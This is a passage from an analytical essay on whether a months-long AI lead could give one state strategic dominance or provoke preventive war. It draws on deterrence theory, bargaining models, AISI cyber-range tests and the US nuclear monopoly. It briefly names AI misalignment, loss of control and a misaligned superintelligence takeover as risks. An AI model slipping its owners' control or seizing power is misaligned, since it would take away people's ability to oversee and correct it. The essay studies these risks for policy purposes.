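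The claim about a lead of months becomes more plausible if the leader uses it to slow the follower's AI development. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a leader that interferes with its adversaries' AI development while building up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. If such sabotage worked for several years, the leader would have time to build the satellites and interceptors, and the follower would lack the AI to counter them.

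Nuclear deterrence may be less useful against sabotage than against invasion. China could threaten nuclear war to stop an army, but few people would believe that it would risk one over a failed training run, especially if it couldn't prove who had caused the failure. The country leading in AI could do serious damage through many such attacks, none of them worth a war. Fearon's auction therefore works only if the follower recognises that its independence is at stake and is willing to bid early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also notes the opposite possibility, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

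### Sudden jumps in late 2026

Two announcements in December 2026 gave some evidence of how abruptly useful capabilities can appear. The first came from AISI, which tests models' hacking abilities on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

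AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over this network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and AISI put the median cost at $168.

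On this test, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within one generation, which is good evidence that a few months can matter. Moonshot's best model was four to five months behind in AISI's cyber tests that autumn, so there could well be periods when American AI can reliably break into networks that Chinese AI cannot.

AISI's test is much weaker evidence about military power. The simulated company had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, but that matters less because a government could presumably get its own country's companies to do the same. Most importantly, breaking into a company network is very different from disabling a nuclear arsenal, since the arsenal's owners can disconnect it from other networks. An attacker would also have to keep the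 weapons disabled until it could destroy them.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

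A secret discovery of this kind is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind than a benchmark score is. A state that found such a weakness first might be able to read some of its rival's messages without the rival knowing. Replacing cryptography takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI know about the weaknesses and plan to move to newer standards in the first half of 2027. A follower that didn't know about them would have no particular reason to hurry, so it might remain exposed for longer than six months.

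But two companies made the discovery separately, so neither seems to have had much of a lead. They also said that it posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Fearon's printed code tables would be safe from any such advance, because a random code that is never reused leaves no mathematical problem for an AI to solve. Reading other messages might help the leader in AI find a rival's submarines, but it would still have to destroy them.

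### Speed, permanence and secrecy

The table applies Katzke and Futerman's conditions to the four routes, for a leader that is six months ahead.

| Route | Could six months be enough? | Could it prevent nuclear retaliation? | Could the leader hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and launchers | Unlikely, since it needs new satellites and underwater drones | Only with a fast strike and missile defence | Partly, by disguising the satellites |
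| Missile defence | Unlikely, since it needs thousands of interceptors | Not against smuggled bombs or torpedoes | Hardly |
| Cyberattack | Possibly | Only for a short time | Probably |
| Economic growth | Only if industry doubles within weeks or months | Not by itself | No |

Cyberattack is the only route that might be both fast and secret, but its effects would probably not last. Fearon points out that the follower would repair its command networks, so the leader would have to destroy the follower's weapons or overthrow its government before the repairs were finished. Satellites and interceptors could have a lasting effect, but they take years to build, which would give the follower plenty of warning.

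A leader only six months ahead would therefore have to combine hacking with weapons it already owned. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind. At such times, most of China's and Russia's nuclear weapons are in known places, because the mobile launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. The leader would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea and hit everything else before anyone could respond. This is much simpler than the task Fearon describes, but still impossible to test.

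A sudden strategic monopoly would also be hard to achieve in Schmidt's scenario, where the follower already expects the leader to destroy it. A government frightened enough to consider bombing data centres would almost certainly move its launchers out of their garrisons and send its submarines to sea, which is a much less drastic step than war. Such a monopoly is therefore most plausible against a follower that isn't worried.

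### Power that leaves nuclear weapons in place

A leader could still become much more powerful without breaking anyone's nuclear deterrent. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) proposes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI stops doing what its owners want
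- downstream political effects

Of the possible effects of advanced AI, only new military capabilities could directly threaten a nuclear arsenal. Some of the others, including loss of control and political effects, could leave the leader worse off. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and protect social cohesion.

CNAS says a country would not automatically gain dominance by building AGI. It would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks could sometimes be unworkable. Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant plan for a drone swarm. Somebody still has to build factories, agree on thousands of details and train an army to use the drones, and people will disagree about much of this. AI could speed up a lot of the work, particularly if robots did the building, but a six-month lead leaves little time.

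Military superiority also has limits as a political tool. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers AI that could carry out a fully disarming cyberattack or locate an adversary's nuclear weapons. It concludes that important limits would remain on what a powerful state could achieve even with these capabilities, and that the capabilities might tighten some of those limits.

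A follower could still lose things it cares about a great deal if its rival gained subnuclear dominance. Fearon expects AI to help armies take or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. He also thinks a country that could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might gain a large advantage, at least for a while. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps China disable American forces in the western Pacific. If the United States had the better AI, it might instead be able to defeat any such attack. China would then keep its nuclear deterrent and independence but might lose any realistic chance of taking Taiwan by force.

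## How the argument compares with ordinary balance-of-power reasoning

Schmidt accepts that small gaps can be tolerable in other international contests but treats AI as an exception. International relations scholars have long studied why states usually tolerate a rival's lead and why they sometimes go to war over one. Their work shows what would have to be true of AI for it to be the exception Schmidt describes.

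### Why states usually tolerate a small gap

Balance-of-power theory starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the theory its best-known modern form, argued that states respond to a stronger rival by arming themselves or by allying with others who fear it. They also copy their competitors' better weapons and better ways of running an army, because states that don't may lose the next war.

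In 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every other ship. Germany took almost three years to put an equivalent into service. Britain could not dictate terms to Germany in the meantime, because one such ship was not enough to win a war, and by 1914 both countries had fleets of them. Germany could tolerate the lag because it could copy the invention before Britain could turn it into overwhelming power.

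Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, accepted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumed have changed. He did not think nuclear weapons had changed them enough, since states still had to look after themselves. A permanent lead in AI might change them enough. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. States can arm, ally and imitate only while nobody can stop them, so a government that already believes the leader will become dominant has little reason to be reassured by balance-of-power theory.

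States that want nothing from each other can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but the same navy could seize German ships and colonies. The problem is severe with AI, because a model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own software can also find flaws in a rival's.

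The security dilemma is milder when defence is cheaper than attack. If 50 cents of defence cancels out a dollar of attacking forces, and the leader spends an extra $100 billion, the follower can restore its security with $50 billion. The leader then responds with $25 billion, and the race dies out. If cancelling out a dollar takes $1.20, each response is larger than the one before. Nobody knows the figure for AI, and it probably differs between uses. Hiding a missile launcher is cheap compared with finding it, while hacking may favour the attacker when a network's owners are slow to repair it.

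Jervis also considers how much a state would lose by trusting a rival that took advantage of it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries. Schmidt's trailing player is in Austria's position because it has to act on a forecast. China's nuclear weapons put it closer to Britain's position, unless the leader's AI can make them useless.

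### The view that parity is dangerous

A minority of scholars think that near-equality in power makes war more likely. According to power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, peace is safest when one state is far ahead, because weaker states can't expect to win a war and the strongest doesn't need one. The theory holds that industrialisation can make a latecomer powerful faster than the international order adjusts to it, and that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order becomes about as powerful as the state that leads it.

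If that is right, Schmidt is worried about the wrong trend. A lasting American lead would help keep the peace, and the danger would come from China catching up, which Schmidt thinks it has been doing.

Parity might be dangerous partly because both sides can more easily expect to win. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) discusses the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the army, and revealing Japan's war plans would have reduced its chances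 of winning.

Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI, which, as Rendall and colleagues write, "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. A company could show its rivals how good its best private model was, but the evidence might help them catch up.

Such misjudgements could cause a war even if neither side's strength were changing. They don't explain Schmidt's scenario, because his two players agree about who is ahead and what will happen next.

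### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War between governments that think ahead is puzzling, because it destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each of them $20. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and no court or police force will hold it to a promise not to. A deal that both sides would prefer to war may therefore fail, even if neither side misjudges the other and the rising state is not unusually greedy.

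In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but control of Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's, would have given it a lot of bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. This reasoning makes Schmidt's scenario more plausible than Schmidt's own account does. The prospect of having to accept American terms on Taiwan, trade and much else might be enough to worry Chinese leaders, even if the United States had no way to "destroy" China.

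Germany was in a similar position in 1914. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it would be able to push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. This reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

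Historians and political scientists disagree about how often such fears are decisive. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

Patell and Guest also point out that promises from a country leading in AI may not last, because governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them, particularly once dominance comes within reach. China might believe an American president's assurances and still worry about the next president.

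Concessions don't always help either, because they may give the other side more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Similarly, the United States could reassure China by selling it more advanced chips, but each sale would strengthen China's position in the next negotiation. In earlier centuries, European powers sometimes managed this problem through "compensation". A state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

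### A worked model

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is both large and rapid. A small model based on Fearon's illustrates this reasoning.

Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period. Each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff today, so having the whole thing for good is worth 10. If the follower goes to war now, it has a 45% chance of winning everything for good, and fighting reduces its payoff by C whether it wins or loses. The expected value of war to the follower is therefore 4.5 − C.

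If the follower keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most 1 in the present period. The follower's chance of winning a war then changes to p′ and stays there. From that point the leader takes as much as it can without provoking a war. The follower is left with what it would expect from fighting at the new odds, or with nothing if fighting would be worse than nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most

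1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10p′ − C)

The model assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker, both know the odds, neither is especially afraid of risk, and a war settles the dispute for good. Its numbers are not estimates for the United States and China.

| Case | Later chance of winning (p′) | Cost of war (C) | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
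| Small shift | 0.40 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | Peace |
| Large shift | 0.05 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | War |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.05 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| Large shift, unreliable attack | 0.05 | 2 | −0.3 | 1 | Peace |

When the shift in power is small, the leader can compensate the follower for its future losses by offering it a good deal now. AI would fit this case if the leader's advantage stayed modest or had little effect on the outcome of a war.

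The large shift represents Schmidt's scenario. The follower will get nothing once its chance of winning has fallen to 5%, and one good period doesn't make up for that. So his conclusion follows from his premises, as long as war does little enough damage and the attack works.

Doubling the cost of war reverses the result, because war then becomes worse for the follower than a bad peace. In this example the follower prefers peace once war costs it more than 3.5, about a third of the 10 at stake. Bombing data centres in the United States could lead to a nuclear war, which would probably cost China far more than that. Chinese leaders might reply that their country's survival was also at stake, which would make any given cost smaller by comparison. If the stakes were worth 20, a cost of 4 would no longer deter them.

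In the unreliable-attack case, the attack has only a 30% chance of halting the shift. If it fails, the follower has started a war it must fight at its later odds. War is then worth 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.3, which is worse than the bad peace the war was meant to avoid. The attack would need about a 63% chance of halting the shift to be worth making. A strike on data centres might well fall short of 63%, because the leader would keep its researchers and knowledge and could rebuild.

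Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, make the more general objection that this kind of theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. A leader whose data centres had been bombed would have at least as much reason as before to seek dominance, and the follower would have no more reason to trust it.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because a sudden shift leaves the leader too little time to make enough concessions. Suppose that the follower's chance of winning fell from 45% to 5% over five periods, by eight percentage points in each. The leader would then be just able to offer enough in every period to keep the peace, even though the follower would end up just as weak as after a sudden shift.

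The model probably overstates how easy it is to provoke a war. If C is 2, the follower attacks whenever its chance of winning is about to fall below 37%, a loss of just over eight points in one period. Real states often suffer declines of that size without starting a war. The follower attacks so readily partly because the leader in Fearon's set-up takes everything the two sides save by not fighting.

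Powell works out the most a rising state could credibly offer, which is everything except what it could gain by fighting. Suppose a later war would also cost the leader 2. With a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 7.5 from that war, so it could credibly leave the follower 2.5. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to the follower, compared with 2.5 for war, so even the large shift need not lead to an attack.

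If AI let the leader win the later war without losses, the leader could credibly promise the follower only 0.5. Peace would then be worth at most 1.45 to the follower, so it would attack. The follower's nuclear deterrent therefore matters even if the follower has become much weaker overall. As long as a war would do the leader great damage, the leader has a reason to leave the follower something, and the follower has less reason to strike early.

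Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may have to spend so much every year on deterring its rival that a single attempt to remove the threat looks cheaper. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists these "costs of peace" among four reasons why rational states might fight. An AI race that took a large share of China's national income every year could create this motive even if China never fell further behind, though an attack would still have to succeed in removing the threat.

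### How the two kinds of reasoning differ

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call economic shifts large and rapid enough to produce preventive war "exceedingly rare". The claim about AI is that it would cause one of these rare shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

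| | Ordinary balance of power | A permanent lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the shift | Years or decades | Months, if AI does most of the research |
| Whether the follower can reverse it | Usually, by growing or copying | Only if it can keep improving and the leader does not obstruct it |
| Whether allies or arms can offset it | Usually both can | Allies help if they have chips or good models, and nuclear arms help if they survive |
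| How visible it is | Fairly visible, since others can count ships, troops and factories | Partly visible, since satellites can see data centres but not private models |

China would have trouble finding allies who could help it catch up in AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the other main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment are mostly American partners. Russia could add nuclear weapons to an alliance but not much compute. But a nuclear-armed state needs allies less than Austria did in 1815, because its own weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

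Scholars disagree about how much of the danger comes from low visibility. In the volume by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies in effect that speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments careless.

### The American nuclear monopoly

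The closest historical parallel is the US nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. That four-year lead over a hostile great power was about eight times as long as the six-month lead that worries Schmidt.

Some people in the West did want to use the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Soviet leaders to give way but was prepared for war if they did not. He later denied holding this view, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. Writers on Russell still disagree about whether he recommended war or only the threat of it.

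Similar calls continued after the first Soviet test. In September 1950 the US Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that month.

In all these proposals, the leader would attack the follower. The commitment problem explains why, since the United States expected its relative position to get worse. The Soviet Union was in the position of Schmidt's trailing player, facing a rival with a weapon it could not match, and it responded by building its own. Its bombers could not reach the American mainland and return, so it had little choice about attacking there. But it did not invade Western Europe either, although its army there was far larger than the forces facing it.

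The nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power than one might expect. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had only nine bombs in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. None was ready to use, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would by itself neither force the Soviet Union to surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

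The attack that Russell's threat implied therefore resembled the model's two cases in which a large shift still doesn't justify war. It would have harmed the United States, because the Soviet Union could have overrun America's allies, and it might not have worked. Soviet leaders seem to have understood this. In June 1948 they blockaded West Berlin, and the United States supplied the city by air instead of threatening to use the bomb.

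The Soviet Union ended the US atomic monopoly by imitation, sooner than most American officials expected. The US government published an official account of its atomic project in August 1945, and spies inside the project gave the Soviet Union detailed designs. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test but before analysts had confirmed it, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The leading country's overconfidence is some evidence against the assumption that both sides know how the race will go.

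The American lead in thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, was shorter. During the debate over whether to build one, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was safe enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters warned, in a passage Jervis quotes, that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months later, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. So the lag was nine months or three years, depending on what counts as catching up, and the lag between AI models depends on the definition in much the same way.

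The United States gained no lasting dominance from this lead. Its first device was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could carry it. By the time both countries had usable hydrogen bombs, ordinary atomic bombs could destroy most of a city, so the new weapon changed less than its supporters had feared.

AI may differ from nuclear weapons in ways that would make a lead last longer. A leader could use its AI to speed up the next discovery, which the United States could not do with its atomic bombs in 1945. A country that can already destroy its enemy's main cities also gains little from more nuclear weapons, so a follower can have enough without matching the leader's arsenal. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which more adds little. AI can also be deployed faster, because its owner can copy it to every suitable chip it has, whereas the United States took years to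 build a nuclear arsenal.

The American nuclear monopoly also ended partly because Truman chose not to use it to stop the Soviet programme. Raids on the Soviet atomic sites might have failed, since American intelligence about them was poor, but his government never tried. A leader in AI might be less restrained, particularly if it could sabotage its rival's research without bombing it.

Schmidt's scenario is also less likely because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and could retaliate with them. The Soviet Union had none between 1945 and 1949, yet it kept its independence.

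## When a government would choose to attack

States often fear and dislike each other, but wars between them are rare, particularly in the past 80 years. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, draws on that record in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks an AI race would cause a war only if it gave some government a motive for using force and that government then decided that force was worth the risks. Schmidt describes the motive in detail but almost takes for granted that a government would decide to use force.

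### What the decision depends on

Two other RAND researchers have made the most systematic attempt to judge how likely such a decision is. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, leave aside whether AGI is technically close and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that they think matter:

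- what kind of shift in the balance of power the attacker expects
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether the attacker thinks conflict is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the trailing country has time to catch up and less reason to fight. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces would take more than a few years to absorb AGI, in which case even a country that lost the race to build it would lose power only gradually.

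The second and third variables work against each other. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is so large that crippling it by force would take much more than a few strikes with low casualties. An attack big enough to work would therefore look like the start of a major war, and the United States would know who had launched it. Hacking, sabotage and assassination are easier to deny, but an operation small enough to hide would probably achieve less. A government would still have good reason to try these methods first, because an attack with little downside can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail.

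The attacker would also have to trust its own forces. Fearon notes that if AI makes hacking easier, a government can't be sure that its military systems will work when it needs them. A follower would have particular reason to worry about this before ordering a complicated strike, because its rival would have better AI.

The fourth variable depends more on politics than on technology. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and, as CNAS notes, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Mueller finds it remarkable that many people predict radical technological change while assuming that hostility between the two countries will stay the same. He expects both to have new leaders before AGI arrives. But some forecasters now expect AGI in 2027 or 2028, when the present leaders will probably still be in office.

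Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A follower would attack only if it expected to end up at the mercy of an enemy set on destroying it, and thought force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy it anyway. The last condition is very hard to meet against a nuclear-armed rival. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Schmidt's follower attacks to prevent a monopoly, so his scenario is the less likely of the two.

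### Why other writers expect escalation

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, by contrast, that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. In their view, no powerful state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They also point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake.

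The two estimates partly concern different events. Hendrycks and Khoja count hacking and sabotage as escalation, whereas Burdette and Demelash give a low probability of war. Both estimates could be right if the United States and China spent years sabotaging each other's AI without fighting.

Calling an attack "unavoidable" is still too strong. A rational government might decide that sabotage would fail, or that a poor bargain was better than nuclear war, as in some cases of the bargaining model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. But the same risks could also provoke an attack. IAPS lists a takeover by misaligned superintelligence among the reasons to expect states to stop a rival's project by force.

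Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. Russia has a weak AI industry, so it is very unlike the follower Schmidt describes. A country six months behind can still hope to catch up by copying and spending, so it has more to gain from waiting than a country many years behind. If desperation causes preventive attacks, a small lag may be less dangerous than a large one.

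In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave reasons for and against expecting an attack. They doubt that a government would go to war soon, partly because officials with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and partly because force might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. A data centre training a dangerous model also looks much like one serving customers, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what they call "ostensibly harmless activity".

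The Cuban missile crisis has been cited as a reason to think a government might attack. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But the crisis is also evidence that frightened governments look for something milder than an attack. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites and advisers who wanted to bomb them, but he chose a naval blockade.

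Data centres are more likely to be attacked in a war over Taiwan. The island is a major source of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over it more likely to end in war. Mueller adds that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Neither side would need to believe that an AI lead could become permanent.

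### Why beliefs matter more than facts

Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI approaches and what it would really do than on what leaders believe about both. A government may attack a rival because it wrongly expects that rival to dominate it permanently. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The opposite mistake would keep the peace for a while. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was hype, they would have no reason to bomb anyone over it, even if the United States were months from dominance.

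The most dangerous belief a government could hold is that its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state that believes this may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to defeat a well-protected nuclear force, but this would prevent such an attack only if the follower's government found his arguments convincing.

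The political scientist Alex Weisiger, writing for Perry World House, thinks military uses of AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how quickly it will change war. His reasons are mostly about how armies adapt. Even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose to opponents who avoid being predictable, and it could not get past a well-prepared defence by reasoning alone. Leaders who understood this would see less advantage in being first and less danger in being second.

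Few of the people who shape opinion about AI have an interest in making that case. Mueller notes that companies have strong incentives to talk up AGI because doing so attracts investment, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. Schmidt's position is awkward too, because each time an influential American says in public that the trailing country will never catch up and could face destruction, Chinese officials have a little more reason to believe it.

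Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a similar dilemma for people who advise governments. Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that convincing leaders of how powerful AI could become could make an attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant sounds crazy. They might not stay ignorant anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. A government that dismissed the danger for years and then changed its mind during a crisis might be more dangerous than one that had already thought about it calmly.

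### Whether the follower could tell in time

A follower that feared permanent domination would want evidence that the leader was close to achieving it. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could get such evidence reliably. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms and better ways of learning from data may matter just as much. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

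Fast progress makes the problem worse, because a breakthrough could be over before spies had reported it. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen American companies that develop frontier AI, some of them at several sites. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks the same as spying to steal its secrets, so it can itself cause a confrontation.

Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake a national cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China was dominant.

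According to Arnold, China can probably track American AI progress more easily than the United States can track China's, because American companies have poor security and operate in an open society. In Schmidt's scenario China is the one watching, so this advantage reduces the risk that it will attack by mistake. The advantage also gives China a better option than war, since spies who can measure the leader's progress can often copy it.

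But good access may not be enough. METR worked inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still thought Anthropic's speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would rarely see as much. It would also have to judge how far a company is from a decisive advantage, which is harder and can't be determined just from how fast the company is improving.

How a government reacts to uncertain evidence depends heavily on what it believed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that its intelligence service raises the alarm 80% of the time when a rival is about to gain permanent dominance, and 20% of the time when the rival is not. Suppose too that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival, and that the government considers nuclear war and permanent domination equally bad. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that the government should accept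 under these assumptions.

| Government's estimate of the danger before the alarm | Its estimate after the alarm | Greatest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 17% | 9% |
| 30% | 63% | 32% |

The same report could lead a government that already feared domination to attack, while a government that thought domination far-fetched could do nothing. If the government considered nuclear war twice as bad as domination, the figures in the last column would halve.

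A government could learn a lot by waiting for a second, independent report. If the first alarm had raised its estimate from 5% to 17%, a second alarm would raise it to 46%, and a report that raised no alarm would bring it back down to 5%. A follower with time to check would therefore be foolish to attack on the first alarm, unless it thought the delay might be fatal.

Arnold and his critics disagree largely about how much time rivals would have to act. Arnold mentions Bostrom's idea of a fast take-off, which would last minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have fully autonomous AI research taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". They accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, but they attribute this risk to the development of superintelligence itself rather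 than to MAIM, the deterrence doctrine Arnold criticises.

That is a reasonable defence of the doctrine, but Arnold's main point about the risk of a mistaken attack still stands. The count of months also starts when AI research becomes fully autonomous, which a rival might not notice until later. In the worked example of growth, the leader's advantage became dramatic only in the last month or two before the curve became vertical. A follower that waited until the gap was unmistakable would have only a few weeks to decide whether to go to war.

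A government may have no clear threshold to watch for. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, or both have it. But it says these phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct, observable moment.

Governments may also hold back when they can't see a rival's progress clearly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the size and duration of any temporary lead to be very uncertain, which makes drastic action less attractive. The Cold War offers some support for this, because Soviet leaders feared an American nuclear first strike but didn't attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYAN to look for signs that the United States was preparing one. Its officers in London had to count lit windows in government buildings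 at night. Oleg Gordievsky, one of those officers and a British agent, later said that they didn't believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

### Whether China sees a race to AGI

In Schmidt's scenario, the trailing player is sure that superintelligence is coming and wants it as much as the leader does. China's leaders may not think this way. CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is probably a messy, still-developing mix of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be.

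Official Chinese documents emphasise using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Even when officials seem to mention AGI, their meaning is not always clear. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

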